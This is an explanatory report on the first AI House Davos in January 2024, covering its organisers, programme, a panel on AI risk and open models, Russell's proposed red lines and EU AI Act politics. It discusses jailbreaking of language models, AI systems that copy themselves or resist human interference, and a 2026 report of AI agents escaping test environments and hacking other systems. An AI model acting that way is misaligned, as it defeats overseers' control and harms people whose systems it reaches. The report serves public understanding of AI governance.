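# AI House Davos 2024: the first programme, its speakers and its debates on AI safety

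## Who set up the AI House and what the 2024 programme offered

AI House Davos was a venue for talks on artificial intelligence (AI) in the Swiss mountain town of Davos. It first opened from 15 to 19 January 2024, at Promenade 68. Six organisations led it: the venture studio Merantix, the ETH AI Center in Zurich, the telecoms company Swisscom, the University of Tokyo's Institute for AI and Beyond, the American computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42. The World Economic Forum held its annual meeting in Davos on the same days, but the AI House was not part of the Forum's official programme and had its own agenda, sponsors and registration.

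The Forum meets by invitation in a congress centre behind a security perimeter. The World Economic Forum's *Rebuilding Trust* (2024), a press release issued the week before that year's meeting, puts expected attendance at more than 2,800 leaders from 120 countries, including over 60 heads of state and government. Outside the perimeter is the Promenade, an ordinary high street for most of the year. During Forum week, companies, governments and foundations take over its shops, hotels and even a church for their own events. Arab News' *Davos diary*, a column about an earlier meeting, says locals call visitors who come only for the Promenade "no badgers". Vanham (2025), in *The Insider's Guide to Davos*, put the number of invited participants at the 2025 meeting at 3,000 and the number of extra visitors for side events at some 20,000. Many of the hosts take no part in the main meeting and pay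 none of its hefty fees, as The Irish Times' *Davos clamps down on gatecrashers* (2025) noted.

The AI House was in this outer ring, 750 metres from the congress centre. People could register online, and The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From The 2024 World Economic Forum Annual Meeting* describes visitors with and without Forum badges in the queue. But the organisers also offered hosts closed-door roundtables for up to 25 people, and journalists had to join a waiting list for each session and could attend only if its host admitted them.

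AI was one of four official themes at the Forum's own meeting, with about 30 sessions according to *AI is the buzz, the big opportunity and the risk to watch* (2024), an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat. Some AI House speakers, such as Meta's Yann LeCun, also spoke at that meeting. The AI House added a full week on AI alone and was open to people without a Forum badge.

### AI policy in January 2024

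Governments had made two agreements on AI in the last weeks of 2023, and both had loose ends when the AI House opened.

On 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain hosted the first intergovernmental AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration there, which the British government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It mainly concerns "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day, plus some dangerous narrower systems. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or loss of control, and worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They promised only to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them, write risk-based policies at home and meet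 again in 2024.

A smaller group went further on the second day. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, accepted that new frontier models need testing for harmful capabilities before and after release. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do some of that testing. China, Switzerland (where the AI House stood) and the United Arab Emirates (the home of G42) signed the declaration but did not join the statement on testing.

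The EU's AI Act was to be binding, but it was not yet law. Negotiators for the European Parliament and for the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional deal on 8 December. The Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, sets out two levels of duty for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie ChatGPT. Every developer would have to draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of the training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" would also have to evaluate them, deliberately attack them to find faults, reduce the risks they found, report serious incidents, secure the models against intruders and report on energy efficiency. A model would automatically fall into the systemic-risk group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps.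 Regulators could also add models on other grounds, such as the number of business users, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023).

Open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt, got a partial exemption. Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), an analysis by a European digital policy think tank, explains that below the 10²⁵ line, developers of open models could skip the technical documentation but not the copyright duties or the training summary. Above the line, they had to meet the systemic-risk duties like everyone else. Paul Keller, who wrote the analysis, thought this was backwards, because any well-run open project produces documentation anyway and the exemption would let a company publish less about an open model than a rival had to publish about a closed one.

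Anyone who discussed the EU's AI Act at the AI House was discussing a text that could still change. Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023) lists the remaining steps as weeks of technical drafting, endorsement by the member states, a legal and linguistic revision, and formal adoption by the European Parliament and the Council. France, Germany and Italy had earlier proposed codes of conduct for AI models, and Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that France and Germany were among the states still arguing for looser rules on the most powerful systems in the weeks before EU ambassadors voted. The ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024, two weeks after the AI House closed, but Kroet (2024), in *EU countries approve technical details of AI Act*, wrote that the outcome had been uncertain until the very end.

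### The initiators and their sponsors

The first public announcement, Cyber Valley's *AI House Davos*, named five initiators: Merantix and the ETH AI Center "together with" Swisscom, the Tokyo institute and HPE. Cyber Valley, a German AI research network that contributed sessions, dates the announcement to 20 November 2023 on its index page, *AI House*. The later launch release, Cyber Valley's *Join the global forum for AI progress at AI House Davos*, lists G42 as one of six initiators. G42's own event page, *AI House Davos*, mentions "four other initiators", one fewer than the launch release implies. Neither the release nor G42's page gives a date or reason for G42 joining.

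They were a mix of companies and university institutes. Merantix, based in Berlin, sets up AI companies in industries such as healthcare and cars. Its co-founder Rasmus Rothe also sits on the board of the German association of AI companies, according to his Berlin Science Week biography. The ETH AI Center is part of ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university. According to SoftBank's *Institute for AI and Beyond Leads Discussions at AI House Davos*, the University of Tokyo founded the Tokyo institute with SoftBank, the Japanese technology group, and others, and profits from ventures based on the institute's research are meant to pay for more research. Swisscom is the largest Swiss telecoms company, HPE sells servers and supercomputers, and G42 sells AI and cloud services.

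The six organisers said they wanted a global conversation between policymakers, academics, industry, investors and civil society, on an "independent platform" and on "neutral ground". That claim is only partly convincing, because four of them sell AI or the machines that run it and used the house to promote their business. Swisscom announced at the house that it would cooperate with the chipmaker NVIDIA on AI supercomputers, according to its press release in Fierce Network, *Swisscom and NVIDIA to develop trusted generative AI solutions*. G42 hosted three panels and three roundtables, and one of the panels included its own chief executive. The choice of speakers was more neutral, since the organisers also invited some of the industry's best-known critics.

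The "partners and sponsors" listed in the launch release include the European Commission, the European Innovation Council, the European AI Forum, Automation Anywhere, the Lausanne technical university EPFL, the consultancy EY, TÜV AI Lab and Cyber Valley, with Forbes, Handelsblatt and Devex as media partners. The release gives no sums and does not separate those who paid from those who contributed only their name or a speaker. A Washington Post report, republished by IOL as *The Davos elite embraced AI in 2023. Now they fear it*, named only HPE and G42 as sponsors.

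### Five days, five themes

Each day had a theme, and Monday's was the state of AI. After an opening ceremony over lunch, the futurist Amy Webb and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, held a session called "AI – The Ultimate Invention". Later panels covered humanitarian uses of AI and AI in peace and conflict.

Most of the policy programme took place on Tuesday, when the theme was opportunities and risks, including a panel on AI safety with LeCun and the physicist Max Tegmark. The day also had a session on sustainability and an evening reception on modern slavery. HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise drives dialogue and buzz on key AI themes* (2024) reports that the former British prime minister Theresa May and Princess Eugenie talked at the reception about how to get company boards and governments to take up the problem.

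Wednesday focused on applications and was by far the busiest day. It began at seven with breakfasts on procurement and company governance, followed by sessions on healthcare, factories, telecoms and the use of language models in large firms. Teruo Fujii, president of the University of Tokyo, moderated a panel on higher education with the heads of Oxford, Chicago, Keio and the National University of Singapore. According to SoftBank's account, some panellists thought that knowing how to ask a good question was becoming more important. When students asked what would happen to the humanities if more people chose data science, some panellists expected interest in the humanities to grow.

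On Thursday, under the heading "The Next Frontier", the organisers scheduled panels on AI in science and AI in space, and a lunch for investors. They also scheduled a session on European sovereignty with Christian Lindner, then Germany's finance minister, and Jonas Andrulis, head of the German model developer Aleph Alpha. Lindner's government had not yet said it would back the AI Act. The day ended with a party until two in the morning.

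According to the launch release, Friday would include a review of the week and a look ahead. The agenda lists three panels that morning, on gaps in women's health data, AI for "hidden champions" (little-known firms that lead their markets) and quantum machine learning.

### Who was due to speak

The researchers included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Gary Marcus of New York University, Tegmark, Andrew Ng, and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was both a researcher and an executive. The other executives included Arvind Krishna of IBM, Brad Smith of Microsoft, and Brad Lightcap and Anna Makanju of OpenAI. Speakers from government and international bodies included Lindner, the United Nations technology envoy Amandeep Gill, Yoichi Iida of Japan's communications ministry, the Swiss state secretary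 Alexandre Fasel, and Kai Zenner of the European Parliament.

These names come mostly from the agenda that AI House Davos put online, which shows only who was scheduled, and some details changed. For one Swiss announcement on Wednesday, the agenda and Cyber Valley give different starting times and partly different speakers. HPE's account also includes two talks by its own staff that are not in the agenda. In one of them, Evan Sparks, who ran HPE's AI business, warned of an AI "monoculture" and argued for making the technology cheaper to enter. Accounts written afterwards report that some people attended. SoftBank's covers the university heads and a panel with Gill, Makanju and Iida, while LatticeFlow, a company that led a roundtable on safety audits, names Marcus, LeCun, Russell and Krishna among those who came.

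Attendance is less certain. SoftBank repeats the organisers' figures: an estimated 5,000 visitors, more than 180 speakers, 44 main-stage sessions and 26 roundtables. HPE wrote of "thousands of attendees". Merantix's *A community that accelerates AI's forward progress* also gives 5,000 visitors, but lists 168 speakers and 60 events and doesn't say which year it means. No source explains how the 5,000 were counted, or whether someone who came on three days was counted three times.

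### How much concerned safety, and how much business

The online agenda has 78 entries: 48 in the main programme (including meals and receptions), 28 roundtables, one announcement and one short "spotlight". This is slightly more than the totals given by the organisers, perhaps because the organisers left out some of the social events.

The table below sorts the entries by title and subtitle alone, so it shows what the organisers advertised, not what people discussed. An entry counts as safety and governance if its title or subtitle mentions safety, misuse, alignment, governance, regulation, trust or transparency. Business use, which takes more judgement to identify, covers companies adopting AI, AI in particular industries (including healthcare, telecoms and entertainment), and startups, investors and the commercialisation of research. It excludes entries on health equity and women's health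 data. Entries that fit both categories, such as the breakfast on company governance, are listed under safety and governance.

| Day and theme | Entries | Safety and governance | Business use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: state of AI | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Tuesday: opportunities and risks | 18 | 12 | 1 |
| Wednesday: applications | 28 | 2 | 16 |
| Thursday: the next frontier | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Friday: review and outlook | 3 | 0 | 1 |
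| Total | 78 | 19 | 27 |

Safety and governance made up about a quarter of the programme, and business use a little over a third. The other 32 entries were a mix of science, education, development, sustainability and parties. Including the terms "risk", "responsible" and "security" raises the safety and governance total to 25 entries, still less than a third of the programme.

Sessions on safety and governance were concentrated on Tuesday, when they made up two thirds of the programme, compared with seven of the 60 entries on the other four days. Several of Tuesday's sessions also overlapped. At ten in the morning, a panel comparing national approaches to AI regulation ran at the same time as a roundtable on how companies assess AI risk.

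## The debate on AI risk and open models

The best-documented of Tuesday's safety sessions is a forty-minute panel called "AI Safety Unplugged: Navigating the Risks Without the Hype". Two of its four speakers were old opponents, Yann LeCun of Meta and Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The other two came from smaller companies. Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant was head of safety at Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, and David Haber ran Lakera, a Swiss start-up that sells protection against malicious prompts.

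The main account is a summary by Lakera, which quotes all four speakers but picked the quotes and gave Haber the last one. A week before the event, Lakera (2024) had announced that Haber would lead the session. In fact the journalist Reed Albergotti moderated it, and he described the mood in Semafor's *Real talk about AI at Davos*. He found LeCun and Tegmark more cordial in person than on X, where they had been quarrelling. Tegmark said that people who knew only their online exchanges would not realise how much the two agreed on. Albergotti added, in brackets, that they mostly disagree. (The two also appeared on another Davos panel, with Tegmark as moderator, which Imagination in Action's *World Stage* advertises.)

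### What the panellists feared

Tegmark is known for warning about human extinction, but in Davos he warned about fakes in elections only months away. "This is going to be the year of fakes," he said, with more than four billion people going to the polls. Lakera quotes no remedy from him. His worry about the supply of fakes was reasonable. Six weeks earlier, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Stuart Russell had passed on to the US Senate an estimate that Russia's 2016 disinformation campaign against the United States cost roughly $20 million and would now cost closer to $1,000. That estimate covers the cost of making propaganda, not whether voters believe it. Tegmark's prediction could also prove right without the fakes changing any election result.

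Goldfarb-Tarrant described a problem that already existed. She said companies deploy language models at extreme scale without a good way to evaluate them, so rare failures and biases spread. If a model fails once in a million uses, for example, a test of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing the failure, but a product with 100 million uses a day will produce it about 100 times a day. She implied that the remedy was better evaluation. LeCun agreed at least that no single test could measure intelligence, because which skills a system has depends on what its builders made it for.

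Haber looked slightly further ahead, to an "Internet of Agents" in which AI programs deal with one another and complete transactions that people used to handle. He expected the connections between them to amplify existing risks. He wanted less public talk about what may happen one day and more about "the 100% certain risks". This emphasis isn't necessarily wrong, but it suits his company, which sells protection against present-day attacks.

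Developers did go on to build systems of many agents. *The Horizon Gap*, a review from August 2026, found that researchers had put far more effort into adding agents and structure around them than into making any one agent better at correcting its own errors. This finding supports the first half of Haber's forecast and gives some reason to take the second half seriously, though the review doesn't measure how much harm the connections add.

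### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun called autoregressive language models "intrinsically unsafe". These models write a text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from those before it. He said that fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good behaviour, could not make them safe because "You can always jailbreak them", meaning that someone will find a prompt that gets round the training.

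LeCun explained the reasoning two months later in a podcast interview, which *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* quotes at length. He said developers can collect common questions and train a model to answer them well, which might cover 80% of what people ask. But training can cover only a tiny part of all possible prompts, so an attacker only has to find one unlike anything in the training data.

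His better-known argument is about length. He gave it in one line in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a Harvard lecture that March. Suppose that each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The first token is right with probability 1−e, the first two with probability (1−e)², and a whole answer of n tokens with

P(correct) = (1−e)^n

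With e = 0.01 and n = 100, that chance is about 37%. It falls to 13% at 200 tokens and about one in 23,000 at 1,000 tokens. A better model with e = 0.0001 only delays the decline, reaching 37% by 10,000 tokens. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The formula holds only if every token is equally likely to be wrong, errors are independent, and errors cannot be corrected later in the text. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in the podcast interview.

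Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the first two conditions. They cite measurements suggesting that only 5% to 10% of tokens really depend on distant context, such as factual claims or changes of topic, while the rest become easier to predict as the text goes on. They therefore split the formula in two, with k key tokens and a much lower error rate for the others:

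P(correct) ≈ (1−e_key)^k × (1−e_non)^(n−k)

This helps less than it seems to. If the one expected error in the 100-token example falls entirely on nine key tokens, each fails about 11% of the time, and the chance of a clean answer is 35%, no better than before. The decay slows only if the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the text, so that a book needs few more key decisions than an essay. Arbuzov and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

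Some test results fall below the formula's predictions and others above them. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models as agents in 23,392 attempts at tasks of different lengths. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of the short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, but the model completed only 22.2%, probably because an agent that makes a wrong move tends to persist in it. The average for all ten models, however, fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the same rough calculation predicts about 34%. Three of the strongest models still completed at least 79% of the longest tasks. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) discusses results of 59% on three-digit problems and 4% on four-digit ones, a drop too steep for any constant e. So e varies with the task and with earlier errors, and an argument that treats it as fixed can't give a reliable limit.

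The third condition matters most. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that a program wrapped around the model could check each step, back up after a mistake and try again. Models are poor at doing this alone, but they do much better with an outside check. In a comparison described in *The Horizon Gap*, GPT-3.5 got 66% of its answers right and corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while the strongest model got 94% right and corrected only 16.7%, presumably because its remaining errors were harder.

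On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Independent mathematicians ran several checkers over it and found every step valid, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). A writer who never corrects anything would need an average error rate of no more than one in 17.4 million lines to have even a 37% chance of getting them all right. LeCun's formula has therefore failed as a limit on how long a correct AI-written text can be.

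LeCun's jailbreak argument is stronger. Lean can certify a proof, but no equivalent can certify that an answer is harmless, which is close to Goldfarb-Tarrant's complaint. LeCun has kept to this argument. Lifeboat Foundation's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, a repost of a podcast description from 2026, lists "LLMs Are Intrinsically Unsafe" among the topics.

### Planning within fixed limits

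LeCun's complaint that language models don't plan underlies both arguments. Bachmann and Nagarajan found some support for it, though they blame the way the models are trained. They gave models a list of the links in a star-shaped graph, with several paths leading out from a centre, and asked for the route from the centre to a given endpoint. The task is easy when worked backwards from the endpoint. During training, however, the model is given the correct route so far and has to predict only the next point, which after the first step it can look up in the list. It never learns to choose the first step, the only one that needs foresight. A Transformer, the usual design for language models, and Mamba, an alternative, both failed. Training a model to predict several tokens at once solved the problem in some settings.

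LeCun wants to replace the whole approach with what he calls objective-driven AI. One part of the system estimates the current state of the world. A second part, the world model, predicts what state would follow from an imagined action. The system then scores each sequence of actions. A task objective measures how far the predicted result is from the goal, and "guardrail" objectives, which nobody can change, add a penalty for anything unsafe along the way. The system searches for the sequence with the lowest total score and only then acts. To answer a question, it would search for a good answer in an abstract form, then turn that into words.

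For a long task, the system would plan at several levels. LeCun's example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. To get to the airport he must find a taxi, to find a taxi he must go down to the street, and so on down to the muscles that lift him from his chair. He said in the interview that nobody knows how to train a system to learn those levels.

Jailbreaking would be harder in such a system because the limits would apply to every plan instead of depending on training examples. But a guardrail can stop only harm that the world model predicts and that someone has written down. LeCun acknowledged both weaknesses, saying that the objective may not match what people really want and that the world model may predict wrongly. Russell calls the first the King Midas problem. In his Senate statement, he described it as the most obvious way for a system with fixed objectives to fail, and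 said that a more intelligent system might resist human interference to achieve the objective it was given.

### How far away human-level AI is

*Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* explains that LeCun calls today's models unsafe but isn't alarmed, because he thinks they are too weak to be a threat. In Davos he said that AI was "nowhere near human-level intelligence" and that he'd be happy to see a machine as smart as a cat by the end of his career. In the interview that March he put human-level AI at least a decade away, "and probably much more".

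His main reason was that text contains too little information about the world. A language model of the time was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2×10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about ten bytes a second. That comes to 1.1×10¹⁵ bytes, over 50 times as much as the model's training data. The commentary in *Highlights* cites a figure for the optic nerve that is ten times lower, which would cut the ratio to about six, and suggests that the real information content is far smaller still.

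He returned to the AI House in January 2026, having left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds world models. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reports him saying that language models have succeeded "because language is easy" and that the industry still has no domestic robots or fully self-driving cars. LeCun also said he could not imagine agents working without being able to predict the consequences of their actions. By then he had a financial interest in this view; The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* puts his company's first funding round at a reported $1 billion.

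At Davos the same week, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called current systems "nowhere near" human level, but gave a 50% chance of reaching it within the decade. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two years. In mathematics, Amodei's prediction has held up better. The Riemann proof came ten months later, and within days Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, the "dual proofs" in the headline of Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. VP ≠ VNP is the algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. It means that some formulas that are easy to write down cannot be computed with a short sequence of additions and multiplications.

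LeCun's Harvard slides had listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things autoregressive models were not good for. He was wrong about mathematics and has quietly dropped the point. By April 2026, in *World Models* (2026), he listed winning the International Mathematical Olympiad among the things AI can do, and complained that it still couldn't clear a dinner table or learn to drive in 20 hours. The Riemann proof did not change his mind. He joked that an AI that cannot drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence, according to Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*.

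The joke leaves out how much has changed, but he has a point. A Lean proof is entirely text, and a computer can check it immediately. Neither is true of clearing a table, so the proofs do not test his claim about understanding the physical world. He still supports that claim with the same examples he used in 2024.

### Who should control the models

The panel also argued about open models. "It's not a binary debate where you open source everything or nothing," Tegmark said. In its summary, Lakera presents this as part of a general wish for balance. It then argues, without naming a speaker, that open models let people build AI for every language and culture, and that they prevent a concentration of power.

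LeCun made that case at length in the March interview. He said that no AI system can be free of bias, because people disagree about what bias is, and that the world therefore needs many systems, which different groups can build on shared open models. He added that the French government would not accept three companies on the American west coast controlling its citizens' "digital diet". Meta also had commercial reasons to favour open models. LeCun explained that the company already had users to earn money from, and that it benefited when outsiders improved the free model or built something useful on it.

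Russell had told the Senate that open models "dramatically" increase the risks from AI, because bad actors can get them freely and easily strip out the guardrails. LeCun argues that, at least for biological and chemical weapons, a language model adds little to a search engine and a library, because the hard part is the practical work. He compared it to building a rocket engine, where even 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions would blow up a dozen before one worked. His argument depends on models staying about as useful as a library, though in mathematics they are already far more useful. *Highlights* regrets that the interviewer didn't press him on this assumption.

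If LeCun is right that anyone can jailbreak these models, open and closed models differ less, because the guardrails on closed models fail too. But the company that runs a closed model can fix a vulnerability or cut off a user, while nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. Tegmark's middle way would have to address this, perhaps by having developers keep models closed above a set level of capability. The EU's AI Act had taken a different approach, relaxing some duties for smaller open models.

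LeCun was due to continue the debate with Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, and Bernhard Schölkopf at a lunch after the panel. Jessica Montgomery, also of Cambridge, was the moderator. Cyber Valley published the question for the lunch, which was how to use open-source development for innovation "without enabling harm", but did not publish an account of the answers. Semafor reported that the audience at a Politico debate elsewhere in Davos favoured open models at the start and closed ones by the end.

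Swiss institutions presented two projects at the house that addressed the concentration of power more directly. On Wednesday they introduced one of them, the International Computation and AI Network, which was to give researchers access to supercomputers, data and expertise, with its first training and research projects in Africa. State secretary Alexandre Fasel, quoted by Greater Zurich Area, warned that private companies held most of the capacity to build generative AI and might favour quickly profitable products that poorer countries can't afford.

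The other project, the Swiss AI Initiative, had a panel on Thursday. ETH Zurich and EPFL had launched it in December 2023 to train language models on Alps, a new supercomputer in Lugano, and had already recruited more than 75 professors. According to The Swiss Times' *Swiss initiative aims to make AI more transparent* (2023), Jan Hesthaven of EPFL, one of the scheduled speakers, had said at the launch that everyone must be able to see how the models were trained and on what data. That is more openness than LeCun's argument requires, because a company can let people download a model and still keep its training data secret. The initiative released its own open model, Apertus, in 2025.

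### Russell's red lines

On Tuesday afternoon Russell and Kay Firth-Butterfield, a specialist in AI governance, were due to hold a 45-minute roundtable called "AI systems, Red Lines, and Value Alignment". AI House Davos's agenda described it as a pragmatic discussion of how to create and implement them. No account of it has surfaced, but Russell's Senate statement from six weeks earlier shows what he meant by red lines at the time.

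Russell wanted developers to prove to regulators that a system is safe before they release it, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. Since "safe" is too vague to prove, he proposed starting with a few plainly unacceptable behaviours: copying itself, breaking into other computers, giving away national security secrets, and defaming real people. A system that did any of these things would have to come off the market immediately. Russell called the rules necessary but not sufficient, and hoped they would push developers to learn how to predict and control what they build. A year later, he explained to reporters that general-purpose AI can go wrong in too many ways for anyone to write down what safety means, but that people can write down some things they definitely don't want (Gu, 2025, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*).

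Russell has often had to explain that by "value alignment", the other half of the title, he does not mean installing one set of values in machines. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes him saying that nobody he knows in the field believes in a single universal set, and reports that he thinks trying to give AI "values" and "ethics" would be dangerous.

Russell's rules would be very hard on open models. Every copy would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. But he also says that users can easily remove the guardrails from an open model, and they could presumably remove the shutdown code too.

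Closed models might not do much better. If LeCun is right that someone can always jailbreak a language model, no developer could prove that its model will never defame anybody, and under Russell's rule no language model could be sold. LeCun would be unlikely to accept this, since he thinks the models are useful and too weak to be dangerous. He and Russell agree more about how controllable these systems are than about how much that matters.

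## Regulation, standards and safety testing

A rule like Russell's needs a government to impose it and someone who can test whether a system breaks it. Much of the rest of the governance programme dealt with one of these two tasks. For many sessions, the only surviving records are the advertised question and the speakers' names, and most accounts of the others come from people who helped run them.

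### Binding law

The hour-long panel "Towards International AI Regulation", on Tuesday morning, was to compare how countries approach the subject. The agenda listed Kai Zenner of the European Parliament, the law professor Philipp Hacker, Miriam Vogel, who heads the American non-profit EqualAI, Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon University, and Rasmus Rothe of Merantix. Zenner, Hacker and Vogel were then due at a 90-minute roundtable on what American and EU rules would mean for business and society worldwide. It began at the same time as the safety panel with LeCun and Tegmark, so the legal experts and the researchers debating AI risk were in separate sessions. A third session, "AI Regulation as a regional moat", was to treat early compliance as a possible advantage over competitors. AI House Davos listed no speakers for it.

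No account of these three sessions has turned up. Nine days after his panel, Hacker briefed journalists on the contents of the AI Act in Science Media Center Germany's *Endspurt beim AI Act* ("Final sprint on the AI Act", 2024).

Germany had not yet decided how to vote, so Thursday's session with its finance minister, Christian Lindner, was the one closest to a real decision. In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy had proposed codes of conduct in place of fixed legal duties for foundation models, also called general-purpose models. The three governments called this "mandatory self-regulation" in a joint paper quoted in TechInformed's *France, Germany, and Italy reach agreement on AI regulation*. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. Euractiv (2023), which had seen the paper, reported that the codes would at first carry no sanctions.

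The reasoning has some merit, since the same model can sort holiday photos or advise a surgeon, and only the second use is dangerous. But a hospital that buys a model can't inspect how the developer trained it and can do little about faults caused by the training. A group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November to warn against leaving foundation models out of the law. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, traced the three governments' position to pressure from two model developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

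Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, was the other main speaker in Lindner's session. The newspaper DIE ZEIT and Bundesdruckerei, the state-owned company that prints German passports, hosted the session, and Jochen Wegner of ZEIT Online moderated. According to Cyber Valley's *European Sovereignty in the AI Era* (2024), an advance announcement, the speakers planned to discuss the European rules on transparency, fairness and accountability. Most of the specific questions were about public institutions: how to find bias in the algorithms they use, how to handle AI in defence, and how to train civil servants. The last topic was capital for start-ups and universities. The announcement doesn't mention whether Germany would vote for the AI Act.

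Twelve days later, Germany decided to back the EU's AI Act. Lindner's party, the Free Democrats, dropped its objections on 30 January, four sources told Reuters. Volker Wissing, the digital minister and a member of the same party, said he had "campaigned until the very end for more innovation-friendly rules", according to Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition*. He also said he had won improvements for small and medium-sized companies, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence Germany announces support for agreement on AI Act*. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU*, describes Wissing as isolated within the coalition by then and says Berlin's decision tipped the balance against France.

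Part of the German AI industry had also come to fear having no law more than having the Act. On 26 January KI Bundesverband (2024), the association on whose board Rothe sits, criticised its definition of AI but asked whether the Act's failure would do more damage. European elections and a new Commission were coming, and companies could face months of uncertainty about what they were allowed to sell. The AI House does not appear in any of these accounts, so there is no reason to think Lindner's session changed the outcome.

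Authorities still encourage codes of conduct but now oversee enforceable rules, according to *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation*, a page by the auditing firm BABL AI that was later updated. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

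The first big cases may test the argument from 2023. In December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. This happened during the developers' own testing, before any customer had applied the technology, so a law that covered only applications would probably not have covered the harm. The AI Act may not cover it either, because some lawyers argue that its research exemption includes such tests, as The Next Web noted in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

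### Rules that work across borders

The Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's 2023 agreement on voluntary principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, is much less demanding. Yoichi Iida of Japan's communications ministry chaired its working group, according to IGF's *Open Forum #26 High-level review of AI governance* (2024). On Tuesday afternoon he was on a panel about how to extend that kind of cooperation. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo moderated. The other speakers were the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, OpenAI's Anna Makanju, and Christoph Winterhalter, who ran the German standards institute DIN and was a vice-president of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

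SoftBank published a short summary of the panel, written with the Tokyo institute that helped lead the AI House. Panellists said that "interoperability" was crucial because countries use AI in different ways. In governance, the word usually means that countries keep their own rules but make them compatible, so that a developer could, for example, use one risk assessment in both Tokyo and Brussels. The panellists also wanted the G7, the UN, companies and standards bodies to coordinate their work. The summary doesn't attribute these views to particular speakers or record any disagreement.

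Iida had already called for interoperability at a UN meeting in Kyoto in October 2023, where he also described Japan's own approach as non-binding, according to Digital Watch's machine-generated summary, *Multi-stakeholder Discussion on issues about Generative AI*. Interoperability suits a country with a non-binding approach because it can cooperate with the EU without copying its law. Its limit is that two governments can agree on the same form for a risk assessment while only one of them punishes a company for ignoring the risks the assessment finds.

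In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting system for the Hiroshima process. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but taking part is voluntary and companies are not fined for poor answers. In June 2025 Iida moderated a discussion with the OECD and others about the state of global AI governance, which Digital Watch summarised in *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025).

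The UN held its own breakfast session at 7:15 on Tuesday with Gill, Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich and the Dutch former politician Marietje Schaake. Its subtitle, "Dive into Governing AI for Humanity", matches the title of a draft report that a UN advisory panel had published the month before. All three speakers belonged to that panel. Their remarks at the breakfast are unrecorded. Elsewhere in Davos the next day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that governments, media and leaders had "exhaustively discussed" AI but still had no effective global strategy for it, Space Daily reported.

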